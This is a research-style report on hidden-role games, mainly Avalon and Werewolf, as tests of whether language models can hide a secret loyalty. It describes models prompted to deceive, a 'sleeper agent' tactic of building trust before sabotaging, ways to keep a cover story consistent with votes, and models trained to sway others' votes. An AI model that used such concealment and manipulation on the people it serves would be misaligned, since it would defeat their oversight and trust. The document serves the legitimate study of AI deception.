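# Avalon as a long-horizon test of hidden loyalty in language models

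## How Avalon works and what its hidden players must conceal

The Resistance: Avalon is a hidden-role table game for five to ten players. Don Eskridge designed it as an Arthurian version of his earlier card game The Resistance, which came out in 2009 and was meant to fix a flaw in games like Werewolf, where players are eliminated one by one, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Resistance, The*. Nobody is eliminated in Avalon. The group sends some of its members on a series of missions, and a minority secretly wants those missions to fail. These players can sabotage a mission only if they are chosen for it, so they have to keep the others' trust.

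Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play Avalon. They want to know whether a model that secretly belongs to one side can hide this from the other players as they see more of its statements, proposals and votes. Avalon players already use the word "loyalty" to mean the team a player is on, as in the frequently asked questions of Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rules reference. This report uses *hidden loyalty* more narrowly, to mean secret membership of a side whose aims conflict with those of the group the player appears to serve.

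### The five-player game

In a five-player game, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players learn at the start who their partner is, while an ordinary good player learns no one else's role. There are up to five missions, and Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, gives the team sizes as 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3. Good needs three successes and evil needs three failures, so a game can end after the third mission.

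Each mission starts with a leader proposing a team of the required size. The players discuss the proposal, then all vote openly and simultaneously to approve or reject it. Approval takes a majority, which is three votes in a five-player game. If the proposal is rejected, the next player around the table becomes leader and makes a new one. Once a team is approved, each member secretly plays a success or fail card, but only evil players may play a fail. A single fail card makes the mission fail, except on the fourth mission in games of seven or more players, which takes two. Everyone then learns how many fail cards were played, but not who played them.

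The two evil players don't have enough of the five votes to approve a team by themselves, so an evil player gets onto a mission only if at least one good player votes for the team. Good needs three successful missions, and only two of the five missions use a team of two, so at least one success must come from a team of three. Only one of the ten possible teams of three has no evil player. Good can therefore win three missions only if it finds that team or if an evil player on another team of three chooses to play success.

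An evil player may let early missions succeed because a failed mission casts suspicion on everyone who went. On a team of two, the good member knows exactly who played a fail. By waiting, the evil player can gain trust and sabotage later missions, which human players call the "sleeper agent" strategy. However, each success gives good one of the three it needs to win.

### Merlin and the other special roles

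One of the three good players is Merlin, who knows from the start who is evil. One of the two evil players is the Assassin. Evil wins if three missions fail. If good completes three missions, evil gets a last chance. According to Dized's *Ending the game and assassinating Merlin*, the Assassin reveals the Assassin card after a discussion and names one good player, and evil wins if that player is Merlin.

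Larger games add roles. Percival, a good player, sees Merlin at the start. If Morgana is also in the game, Percival sees both but doesn't know which is which. Mordred is an evil player whom Merlin cannot see.

| Role | Side | What the player knows at the start | What the player has to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal Servant | good | nothing about the others | nothing, though some feign knowledge to protect Merlin |
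| Merlin | good | who is evil, except Mordred | the knowledge |
| Percival | good | who Merlin is, or two candidates if Morgana plays | which players those are |
| Minion | evil | who the other evil players are | loyalty |
| Assassin | evil | the same | loyalty |
| Morgana | evil | the same | loyalty, and from Percival the fact that she is not Merlin |
| Mordred | evil | the same | loyalty |

Researchers choose different sets of these roles. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a six-player game in which Merlin, Percival and two servants play against Morgana and the Assassin. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) also seats six players, with missions of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4 members, but drops the special roles to study how agents detect deception, not how they produce it. Results from that version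 provide no evidence about how agents handle a secret like Merlin's.

### When every proposal fails

Under the published rules, evil also wins immediately if the players reject five proposals in a row for the same mission. Dized gives this rule for Avalon, and Western University's archive entry *The Resistance* gives it for the parent game. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) kept the rule for DeepRole, a program that learned Avalon by playing against itself and did not talk with other players.

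Most of the language-model versions use a different rule. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), the first benchmark of language models on the game, sends the fifth team on its mission without a vote once four have been rejected, so that the game doesn't go on forever. Ellawela does the same. Wang and colleagues pass the leadership on after a rejection and mention no limit in their summary of the rules.

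This changes what a hidden player can do and what the others see. Under the published rule, an evil player can vote down team after team while sounding merely careful. Light and colleagues advise good players that rejecting is usually better than approving, so a string of rejections need not look odd, and it moves evil towards a win without anyone playing a fail card. A good player who rejects the fifth proposal risks handing evil the game, so anyone who wants to pass as good has to approve it, however bad the team. An evil player who rejects it achieves nothing if the three good players all approve it, and comes close to revealing their loyalty.

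Automatic approval removes that vote, and with it one chance for an evil player to reveal itself. It also lets the fifth leader choose any team, so if that leader is evil, an evil player can join a mission without having earned any trust. Sensible good players would probably approve the same team under the published rule, because rejecting it would lose them the game immediately, and mission results may therefore often be the same. But evil has one fewer way to win in the research versions, so win rates from the two kinds of game are not strictly comparable.

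### Two secrets, two cover stories

Evil players hide which side they are on, while Merlin hides knowledge but not loyalty. This difference matters for interpreting the experiments.

Each of these players needs a *cover story*, an account of itself that stays consistent with its public statements, proposals and votes. Players may lie about their role, side and beliefs, and the rules forbid only showing their card as proof. The *public record* of every proposal, approval vote, mission result and statement limits which lies are believable. An evil player who voted for a team that then failed has to explain why a good player would have done the same, and that explanation must still fit the record two missions later.

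Merlin has to pass as an ordinary servant who has worked things out from the same record as everyone else. Light and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. After a failed mission, one player argues that two members of the team are evil, because both approved it and one of them proposed it, and then names a clean team for the next attempt. The reasoning is sound, but so good that it gives the speaker away. One of the accused is the Assassin, who correctly names the speaker as Merlin. Light and colleagues advise both kinds of hidden player to act ignorant, since anyone who is too sure of something seems to have private information. Servants, by contrast, should act as if they knew more than they do, so that the Assassin has more than one candidate.

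So Merlin has to share enough knowledge to help the other good players avoid bad teams, but sharing it too plainly loses the game at the end. Evil players face a similar tradeoff, because their job is to sabotage and sabotage incriminates them. In both cases a single *disclosure*, a statement or act that reveals the player's side or knowledge that only its role could have, may undo an hour of good play.

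### Seating a language model at the table

A language model only takes in a text prompt and writes a continuation, so researchers write an ordinary program to deal the roles, count the votes and keep the score. Whenever a player has to act, this program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. In AvalonBench, the prompt contains the rules, the player's role and private information, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion and a request, such as to choose a team. A second call to a model turns the free-text answer into a move that the program can read. Ellawela asks for proposals and votes in a fixed format from the start. Wang and colleagues gave up on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, because its answers didn't keep to the format they required.

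One model can fill all five seats, an arrangement known as self-play. The Assassin and Merlin then differ only in the text each receives, and the loyalty the model has to hide is one that the experimenters assigned to it in a sentence or two. Before they speak, Ellawela's evil players read, "Remember to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy." AvalonBench gives every player, including the evil ones, an identity prompt that says "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". An evil player that followed this instruction literally would be bad at hiding its loyalty, although the rules text in the same prompt warns that players should rarely reveal who they are.

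A hidden player also needs a private place to think, because if it plans its sabotage in the text that the others read as its speech, they learn its role before the first vote. Wang and colleagues ask the model for two outputs, a private thought and a public statement, and add only the statement to the log that all players see. The experimenters can read both, so they can compare what a player said with what it had written privately just before.

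The model keeps no memory of the game between calls, so its only information about earlier rounds is what the program puts into the new prompt. Programs differ a good deal in what they include. Ellawela supplies the mission history, vote records and discussion transcripts. Light and colleagues have the model rewrite a running summary after each round, and their basic version passes on the mission results without individual votes. Wang and colleagues also carry forward each player's latest guesses about the others' roles. A human spy who voted against a team to look careful would remember why, but a model has to find that motive in its prompt or infer it from the vote alone. If the model later contradicts itself, the summary may be as much at fault as the model.

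### What "long-horizon" means here

Light and colleagues estimate that a game usually takes around 15 to 20 rounds of discussion, with a maximum of 25 (five proposals for each of five missions). They assume that each of the five players contributes two sentences per round, which gives about 5,000 words per game. They used a running summary because that much text was hard for GPT-3.5, the model they mainly tested, to handle, though it is not much for a newer model.

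*Long-horizon* here refers to the number of commitments each player accumulates, rather than to days or weeks of work. A game among people takes about half an hour. Over 15 to 20 rounds, each player leads three or four times, votes in nearly every round and speaks in all of them. For a hidden player, each of these acts must both serve the secret aim and fit the cover story, and none can be taken back.

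Serrino and colleagues calculated that five-player Avalon, even without any talk, has at least 10^56 distinct information sets, or situations as a single player can tell them apart, compared with about 10^47 positions in chess. The length of a game may also cause trouble for language models. Rahimirad and colleagues checked how well good players' votes distinguished teams with evil players from teams without them. They found that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and an agent built on the method of Wang and colleagues both got worse in the fifth round, when the history was longest. Evil players may or may not find it equally hard to keep their secret late in the game, since a long record gives them more to stay consistent with but also gives their opponents more to lose track of.

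## What team proposals, votes and missions add to Werewolf

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is like Avalon in that an informed minority hides in an uninformed majority. Each night the werewolves secretly agree on a villager to kill, and that player leaves the game. Each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf, and in most versions the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number. The villagers usually include players with special roles, such as a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player from the night's attack.

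*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses Werewolf and Avalon as members of one mathematical class. It observes that players on the hidden side give themselves away at once if they send a message that no honest player could have sent. This applies to both werewolves and evil players in Avalon, but in Avalon the message also has to fit more public actions by the player than in Werewolf.

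### The hidden player's job in each game

Avalon doesn't eliminate players, so evil players have to maintain their cover story for the whole game. In Werewolf, a werewolf who is voted out has failed but can stop lying. The werewolves can also kill a villager who has come close to the truth. That villager's earlier statements stay in the public record, but nobody is left to press the point. In Avalon, a player who noticed a contradiction during the first mission can still raise it and vote during the fifth. The cover story has to last even longer in Ellawela's experiments, where players remember one another from earlier games.

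Players also commit themselves more often in Avalon. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play six-player Werewolf and five-player Resistance, the game Avalon is based on, which has no Merlin, for 270 games each. They counted about 1.3 votes per werewolf per game of Werewolf and about 4.7 team proposals per game of Resistance, with every player voting on each proposal. A vote in Werewolf names one suspect, while an approval vote covers a team of two or three people, any of whom the voter may already have praised or accused.

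This difference matters less if players approve everything. In those games, three in four proposals led to a mission, so the games were much shorter than the 15 to 20 rounds of discussion that Light and colleagues expected. When playing for the Resistance, the open model Qwen3-32B approved 97% of teams with a Spy on them and 99% of teams without one. The others learn almost nothing from a "yes" by such a player, and a hidden player can also approve almost every team without risk.

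A failed mission in Avalon narrows down the suspects more than a killing in Werewolf does. After a killing in Werewolf, the choice of victim may be a clue, but any living player could be one of the killers. A fail card in Avalon came from one of the two or three players on the mission team, and everyone knows who they are and how many fail cards were played. If a team of three in a five-player game gets two fail cards, both evil players were on it. This clears the two players who weren't on the team, and the team's one good member knows that the other two are evil.

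He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, write itself a strategy guide for Resistance from the rules alone. The guide told Spies to fail every mission that both of them were on. Spies who followed it failed 38 missions together, up from 15 without the guide, and their wins fell from a third of their games to one game out of 60.

Evil players in Avalon also choose when to sabotage missions, and the "sleeper agent" strategy depends on that choice. Werewolves kill every night, and they would gain little trust by holding back because nobody sees them kill.

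Werewolf's Seer and Avalon's Merlin both have reason to hide their roles. The werewolves will want to kill a Seer they can identify, but the Seer can choose when to announce what the inspections found, and doing so may win the game. Merlin can't make a similar announcement without showing the Assassin whom to name, and so has to keep the secret until after the last mission.

### A vote that contradicts an accusation

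The pieces of the record can together help expose a hidden player. For example, a game has five players, A, B, C, D and E, and the last two are evil. A is an ordinary servant and knows only that A is good. As far as A knows, the evil pair could be any two of the other four players, which gives six possibilities: BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE.

A and D go on the first mission. D chooses not to sabotage it, and the mission succeeds. Strictly speaking, A has learned nothing, since an evil D could have played a success, so all six possible evil pairs remain.

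The second mission takes A, B and D, and one fail card turns up. A didn't play it, so B or D did. This rules out only the pair CE. B appears in three of the five remaining pairs and so does D, so if A gives each pair the same weight, B and D are each evil with probability 3/5. C and E are at 2/5. (A might think BD less likely than the others, because one of the two would have had to hold back. That lowers B and D equally.)

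D now has to blame someone. An honest D would know that the fail came from A or B. Accusing A would be a poor choice, because A knows the accusation is false and is the player who already has some reason to trust D. So D tells the other players that B caused the fail.

The third mission needs a team of two. B is the leader and proposes B and E, who hasn't yet been on a mission. This is sensible for B, but A and C both have good reason to refuse. For A, the team is clean only if the evil pair is CD, which is one of five possible pairs. C, who wasn't on either earlier mission, still has six possible pairs, and the team is clean in only one of them. If A and C vote against the team and B and E vote for it, D's vote decides.

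D's side wants the team to go because E can sabotage the mission and put evil one failure away from winning. But D has just told everyone that B is a saboteur, and a good player who believed that would not send B on another mission, so D has to vote against the team to stay consistent with the accusation.

Suppose D votes for it anyway and E plays a fail. A can now also rule out CD, since neither was on the team. Four pairs remain: BC, BD, BE and DE. B is in three of them and D in two, so B rises to 3/4 and D falls to 1/2. Going by the missions alone, D has done very well, because the sabotage succeeded and B, whom D framed, looks guiltier than before.

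D's vote removes D's advantage over B if A thinks that an evil D would be twice as likely as a good D to accuse B and then approve a team with B on it. The two pairs that include D then count double, so the weights are 1 for BC, 2 for BD, 1 for BE and 2 for DE. B and D each have a 4 in 6, or 2/3, chance of being evil. If A takes the vote as proof that D is evil, only BD and DE are left, and B's chance drops to 1/2.

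| D's vote on B and E | The team goes and the mission fails | The players reject the team |
|---|---|---|
| Against | The missions put B at 3/4 and D at 1/2. D warned the others about B and voted accordingly. | B and D stay at 3/5. D's vote fits the accusation, but evil has lost a chance to sabotage. |
| For | The missions put B at 3/4 and D at 1/2, but D helped to send a player D had accused. With the double weighting, both are at 2/3. | Evil gains nothing and the contradiction remains. With the double weighting, D is at 3/4 and B at 1/2. |

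The best result for D is to vote against the team and have it approved anyway, which would need A or C to vote for it. D can't easily arrange that, since any argument for approving the team is an argument for trusting B.

D could claim to have approved the team to test B, since with one success and one failure so far, good can survive another failure. A might believe this, but D would then have to treat the failure as proof against B and vote against every later team that includes B, even one that would suit evil.

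In Werewolf, a hidden player has to choose between looking innocent and helping its side much less often than in Avalon. A werewolf can falsely accuse a villager and then vote to eliminate that villager, which is consistent with the accusation and helps the werewolves. The conflict arises mainly when suspicion falls on the other werewolf, because defending a partner looks bad and voting against one may lose the game. Among the models that He and colleagues tested as werewolves, GPT-5-mini never voted against its living partner, GPT-4o did so in 3% of its votes, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in 36%. Given its size, Qwen3-1.7B was most likely confused about who its partner was.

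How much D's vote matters also depends on how the other players reason. The basic good-side bot that Light and colleagues wrote for AvalonBench rules out impossible evil pairs just as A does, but it ignores votes and discussion. Against a table of these bots, D could accuse B and still approve B's team, and the contradiction would not count against D. Not sabotaging the first mission might still help D, because the bot breaks ties in favour of a team that has succeeded before.

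### Accusations, claims and lies in Werewolf

Werewolf is in some ways better suited to studying lies, because its players have little to go on apart from talk. They accuse each other directly and claim roles. A claim such as "I am the Seer, and I inspected B last night" is either true or false, and the experimenters know which. An Avalon player's opinion that a team feels risky is harder to classify as true or false.

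Researchers are still building on the game for this reason. *Game Arena* (2026), which pits models against each other in several games, uses an eight-player version in which a model may have to manipulate others in one role and detect manipulation in another. *Beyond Survival* (2025) instead uses televised games between people and asks models multiple-choice questions about what the players did. The questions cover skills such as inferring roles, reasoning about deception and speaking persuasively, so a model's score doesn't depend only on whether its side won.

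The most detailed attempt to label individual lies comes from Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*. Their games have four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. Before each turn in the debate, players bid a number from 0 to 10 to show how urgently they want to speak. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, which of four kinds of deception it used:

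- omission, which leaves out something relevant
- distortion, which bends a true fact
- misdirection, which draws attention elsewhere
- fabrication, which invents something false

The other players, who can't see this label, give the same statement a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The experimenters can then separate how often a player lies from how often it gets caught, which they couldn't do from a win rate.

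Each player's suspicion of another is a running average that gives the latest statement a weight of 0.7 and everything before it 0.3. A slip therefore counts for 70% of the score when the player makes it, 21% after that player's next statement and about 6% after the one following. The score mostly reflects recent statements, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as letting trust settle only after repeated patterns. In the Avalon example, by contrast, once A has ruled out CE, later conversation can't bring it back.

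Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. According to the paper's abstract, werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was about 52%. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the Doctor stayed around 44–46%. This suggests that werewolves found it harder to hide as the discussion went on, even without missions to expose them.

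The figures need caution because they are inconsistent. The abstract gives 7,320 statements, but the breakdown by role contains 324. In that breakdown, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, about three-quarters, which is far above 31%. Average suspicion of the Doctor is 61% there, higher than for any other role. Agarwal and colleagues also write that players catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but in their table observers flagged 40% of fabrications and 58% of omissions. They don't name the model that played.

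Speakers' labels of their own lies are also hard to interpret. Villagers called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves, although an ordinary villager has no side to hide. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to hedging and cautious omissions. If they are right, the label covers far more than hiding loyalty, and anyone using the method for Avalon would need a separate label for statements that hide a player's side.

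### The same models in both games

Two projects from 2026 have run the same models in both Werewolf and Avalon, or in close variants of them. They test some of the effects that Avalon's rules should have, but neither checks whether a hidden player's statements stay consistent with its votes. The claim that Avalon requires a more durable cover story is therefore still mostly an inference from the rules.

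If proposals, votes and missions carry information of their own, good players should lose less when discussion is removed from Resistance than when it is removed from Werewolf. He and colleagues tested this by replaying the same deals, with the same models in the same seats, but without the discussion phase. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, and the Spies' win rate in Resistance rose from 59% to 70%. The rise was smaller in Resistance, as expected, but the difference between 17 points and 11 isn't large for 270 games per condition, and I would not attribute it to votes and missions alone. Much of the effect in Werewolf comes from the Seer, a role that Resistance doesn't have. Without discussion the Seer can't report its inspections, and the other villagers voted for a werewolf only 40% of the time, about as often as they would have by voting at random.

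He and colleagues also replaced the discussion with a private turn for each player to reason. The werewolves still won 69% of games, so removing the discussion hurt the villagers mainly by depriving them of each other's information.

Skill at hiding in one game doesn't seem to predict skill in the other. When the same model played every seat, Gemma3-27B won 50% of games as the werewolves and 93% as the Spies, while Qwen3-4B won 73% and 48%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two sets of win rates is only about 0.1. These rates also depend on how well each model plays the good side, so they measure concealment only roughly at best.

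Written advice had mixed results. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself and then write a guide based on them. The Werewolf guide recommends building a consistent persona before starting to lie and reusing the same explanation in replies and votes. With it, the werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%. With a Resistance guide written the same way, the Spies' win rate went from 33% to 37%, which is not a clear change over 60 games. After the model revised both guides once, the win rate was 47% in each game, so these results don't show that advice helps less when lies have to fit votes and missions.

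In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small open models by rewarding them for correctly guessing which side each player was on. They tracked one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, round by round. Its Avalon scores measure the accuracy of these guesses. Its Werewolf scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed werewolves and false accusations, so the scores for the two games can't be compared directly.

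| | First mission or day | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, before training | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Avalon, after training | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, before training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Werewolf, after training | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model guessed worse in both games as the record grew. After training, it did better in later rounds than in the first. A long record therefore endangers a hidden player only if opponents can use it, whether it consists of Werewolf's accusations and deaths or Avalon's missions. The preprint is unfinished in places and describes another of its Avalon curves as a placeholder.

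*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023), an older study, reports better role predictions for Werewolf than for Avalon, which suggests that Avalon is harder to read. But its Werewolf data include roles such as the Troublemaker and the Robber, which belong to One Night Werewolf, a short variant with a single night and a single vote. The two tasks therefore differed in both roles and game length. This illustrates why the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cautions that comparisons across games need details of both the protocol and the models.

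Zhang and colleagues also trained models to influence other players. In One Night Werewolf, the model played a Minion who had to shift votes from the werewolf to another player it chose. In Avalon, the model made one public statement about a proposed team, and the experimenters compared the other players' votes before and after. Success rose by 11–21% for the five models in Avalon and by 2–29% in One Night Werewolf, so the gains were more even in Avalon. The Minion's task was harder because it also had to pick a believable target. The Avalon task ended after one statement, so the model never had to defend that statement on a later mission.

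## What perfect concealment would look like

Whether a hidden player can escape a bind like D's depends on how well everyone plays. Two analyses show what happens in small games when both sides play as well as possible. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Solving Avalon with Whispering*, solved the simplest versions by hand, assuming that any two players can whisper to each other unnoticed. Carminati and colleagues later computed exact solutions for several games with five and six players, which confirmed his figures and corrected one of his simplifications.

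Both analyses look for the *value* of the game, which is the share of games that good can be sure of winning whatever evil does. Carminati and colleagues assume that good chooses its plan first and that evil knows this plan in full. The reverse order would spoil the game, even though it seems less harsh on good. If evil had to fix its plan first, good could choose a plan that includes a long password. All the good players would announce it at the start, exposing the evil players, who wouldn't know it.

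### A mediator everyone can write to

Suppose the table has one extra participant, the mediator, who is certainly good, goes on no missions and can exchange private messages with every player. Carminati and colleagues prove that good can do no better than to repeat a simple routine:

1. Every good player truthfully tells the mediator what they know.
2. The mediator sends every player, good or evil, a recommended action.
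3. The good players do what the mediator recommends.

The proof works because the mediator could carry out any cleverer scheme by itself. It would simulate each player's part, including all the messages, and pass on only the resulting moves.

Evil players can lie to the mediator and ignore its advice. A message that no good player could have sent would expose them, so they lose nothing by sending only messages that a good player might have sent. The analyst therefore has to consider only a short list of possible lies instead of every possible conversation. In a game without special roles, a good player knows nothing about the others, so an evil player only has to claim the same ignorance. If Merlin is in the game, an evil player can also claim to be Merlin and name the wrong people as evil.

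A real game has no mediator, but players with private channels can replace it as long as fewer than half of them are evil. They use secure multi-party computation, cryptographic protocols that let a group calculate something from secret inputs without revealing them. Each player holds a fragment of the mediator's memory, and the evil minority has almost no chance of reading all of it or stopping the calculation.

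But imitating a good player doesn't always work. Carminati and colleagues give the example of a game in which two good players and one evil player elect one of the three, and that player's side wins. If the two good cards are identical, the evil player claims to hold one too, and the good players can't do better than pick at random and win two games in three. Now suppose the two good cards have different words on them and each player announces a word. There is no spare good identity to claim, so the evil player has to repeat one of the two words or stay silent, which is a giveaway. If one word comes up twice, the player with the other word must be good. The good side therefore wins every time, however well the evil player lies.

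### Three guesses at ten trios

In five-player Avalon without special roles, good wins 30% of games under perfect play. At the start, the mediator can't tell which of the ten possible trios is good, because all five players tell it the same thing.

Evil can limit good to a 3/10 chance of winning the missions by letting both two-person missions succeed and sabotaging every three-person mission that includes an evil player. Good then needs one success from the other three missions, which it gets only by sending all three good players together. If two evil players on the same team have a convention for which of them plays the single fail card, a failed mission rules out only the trio that went. Good therefore has three guesses among the ten possible trios.

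Good can also guarantee a 3/10 chance of three successful missions. It picks three trios in advance and sends the first until a mission fails, then the second until another fails, then the third. When a mission takes only two players, it sends two members of the current trio. If the all-good trio is among the three, at most two missions fail however evil times its sabotage, so the other three succeed.

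It follows that evil loses nothing by letting both two-person missions succeed, and Carminati and colleagues prove that this also holds for five-player games with special roles. Always sabotaging the first mission would hurt evil if the good players expected it. In three deals out of ten, both players on the first mission are good, so the mission succeeds and everyone learns that they can be trusted. Only three candidates remain for the third good player, and good can still win after two failures, so its win is certain. In the other seven deals the mission fails, which rules out three trios and leaves good two guesses among the remaining seven. Always sabotaging the first mission therefore raises good's overall chance of winning from 30% to 3/10 + 7/10 × 2/7, or 50%.

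People can easily underestimate how much evil players gain by waiting. Pavel Panchekha, who wrote a program to solve the game, first estimated that good wins about 80% of the time. He lowered his estimate to around 30% after noticing that the program didn't properly handle strategies in which evil players hold back more than once. He concludes that evil players should sometimes let missions succeed.

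Christiano had assumed that the two smallest missions always succeed. According to Carminati and colleagues, this is correct in games without special roles, and also when good's plan never reveals anything about Merlin, as in his analysis. It isn't correct in general, because each team the mediator proposes can give the Assassin another clue about Merlin, so good may want to show as few teams as possible. In the six-player games with Mordred, skipping the two smallest missions changes the value slightly, and only the single two-person mission can safely be skipped. Christiano's second post, *Simplifying Avalon* (2018), argues that many of the game's complications stop mattering when people play well enough. It describes the correct rule for six players, which Carminati and colleagues proved.

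### Merlin's secret and the Assassin's guess

With Merlin and the Assassin in a five-player game, good's share of wins rises to 2/3. The blog post *Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben, 2017) shows why with a pen-and-paper method. Every player secretly writes a list. Merlin writes down the three good players, while the two servants write gibberish. The evil players can write whatever they like. Someone shuffles the lists, and the group follows one of the readable ones until a mission fails, then switches to another. At most two readable lists are false, so at most two missions fail and good always gets its three successes.

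The Assassin then has to name Merlin. The shuffle hides who wrote which list, so the Assassin can't tell the three good players apart and is right one time in three. The good team can't reduce that chance, since an Assassin who guesses at random does equally well.

In this version of the game, three missions succeed however well the evil players lie. Evil can win only by guessing who Merlin is at the end, so the secret that matters is Merlin's identity. As Ben points out, without the Assassin, Merlin could announce the evil players' names, and evil would lose even if an evil player also claimed to be Merlin. This method stops working at seven players, because there are then three evil players, and their three false lists can make three missions fail.

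Carminati and colleagues calculated the values below. The last two columns split the five-player value into the chance that three missions succeed and the chance that the Assassin then names Merlin.

| Special roles | Good wins, five players | Good wins, six players | Three missions succeed (five players) | Assassin then names Merlin (five players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 (30.0%) | 1/3 (33.3%) | 30.0% | no Merlin |
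| Merlin | 2/3 (66.7%) | 3/4 (75.0%) | 100% | 33.3% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 731/1782 (41.0%) | 6543/12464 (52.5%) | 66.9% | 38.7% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 5/18 (27.8%) | 99/340 (29.1%) | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 67/120 (55.8%) | too large to solve | 90.5% | 38.3% |

Adding Mordred lowers good's win rate by about 26 percentage points in the five-player game. Merlin sees only one of the two evil players, so good has to guess about the other and loses a third of games on the missions. The Assassin also identifies Merlin more often than chance, because the teams the mediator sends partly reflect what Merlin told it. Adding Percival and Morgana reverses more than half of the drop in good's win rate.

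The game with two Mordreds shows how the teams reveal who Merlin is. Merlin sees no evil players in this version, but is still the only player who can truthfully claim to be Merlin. In the solution that Carminati and colleagues describe, the evil players act like ordinary servants and don't claim to be Merlin, so the mediator knows that the one player who does, A, is good. The all-good trio must be one of the six, out of ten, that include A, so three guesses among those six give good a 1/2 chance of finding it.

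The mediator sends A, B and C, then A, B and D, then A, B and E. If the first team succeeds, the Assassin can't tell its members apart and names Merlin one time in three. If a later team succeeds, Merlin must be A or B, because only they have been on every team. The first case has probability 1/6 and the second 1/3, so Good's chance of winning is 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18. B serves as a decoy, because if only A were on every team, the Assassin would be sure who Merlin was.

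If Merlin told the mediator nothing, good would find the right trio in 3/10 of games and survive the Assassin's guess in 2/3 of those, so it would win 1/5 of games overall. Good wins more often when Merlin shares information, even though this makes the Assassin's guess more accurate. This is the easiest of the newly solved games to explain. The other new solutions mix many strategies at random, and Carminati and colleagues suspect that people couldn't understand most of them.

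### Votes that give nothing away

In these solutions, the mediator chooses every team. The leader proposes it and all five players approve, including the evil ones. An evil player could refuse, but the three good players are a majority and can approve the team alone. If an evil leader proposes a different team, the good players reject it, and a good leader gets a turn within three proposals. Carminati and colleagues prove that the value of the game is the same if the mediator dictates who goes. Since good and evil players act the same way, their proposals and votes don't reveal which side they are on. It also makes no difference whether the fifth proposal is approved automatically, because the group never gets that far.

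In the earlier example, D got into trouble by accusing B. Under the mediator's plan, D accuses nobody and approves B's team because everyone approves every team. D claims only to be an ordinary good player, and only the mission results are evidence against that claim. Votes can therefore expose only players who play differently, for example by making an accusation that a later vote contradicts.

An evil player can't create this situation alone, though. When good players vote according to their own suspicions, an evil player has to invent suspicions and vote in line with them, because approving every team might stand out. The mediator removes this need by taking away everyone's reason to use their own judgement.

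### How much depends on the private channels

Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play to involve cryptographic protocols that look nothing like ordinary talk. They accept that people who can only speak in public can't reasonably run such protocols. They leave open whether the value of a game with only public talk can be computed in finite time.

This limits the 2/3 result much more than the 3/10 result. Without special roles, good needs no private channel, because the players can choose their three trios by seat number before anyone deals the cards. Evil doesn't need one either to let the small missions succeed and claim ignorance. Merlin needs a private channel, or something like Ben's shuffled lists, to tell the others who is good without revealing who is speaking. The language models in the experiments speak to the whole table in plain English, so their good side could not be expected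 to reach 2/3.

At the other extreme, DeepRole, the program by Serrino and colleagues, plays the version with Merlin and the Assassin without any conversation. It learned through counterfactual regret minimization, a method that plays a game repeatedly and makes a move more likely if it would have led to better results. The full game is too large for this, so DeepRole looks only a little way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate each side's chances from there. With more than two players, the method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal strategy.

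DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal the roles to five players. It updates them from the public record as follows:

belief in a deal ∝ prior × consistency × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅

The prior is 1/60 for every deal. Each P is the probability that the player in that seat would have acted as they did if they had the role that deal gives them and followed DeepRole's strategy. A vote like D's affects the calculation through these probabilities. The consistency term is 1 if the deal is logically possible and 0 if it isn't.

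DeepRole needs this deductive step because it calculates the five probabilities separately. Suppose A, B and D go on a mission and it fails. In a deal where all three are good, each would certainly have played a success, so their separate probabilities don't rule out the deal. But someone played a fail, so the deal is impossible, and the consistency term removes it. In computer tournaments, a version that lacked both this step and a specialised layer in the neural networks was weaker than the full program.

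Serrino and colleagues then put DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that mixed people and programs. The people knew which players were programs and could chat, but DeepRole did not read or write messages. The table gives the fifth player's win rate in these games and in comparison games with only DeepRole agents or only people.

| Other four players | Fifth player's side | DeepRole as fifth player | Human as fifth player |
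|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | good | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepRole | evil | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Humans | good | 51.4% (37 games) | 40.3% |
| Humans | evil | 67.4% (43 games) | 59.7% |

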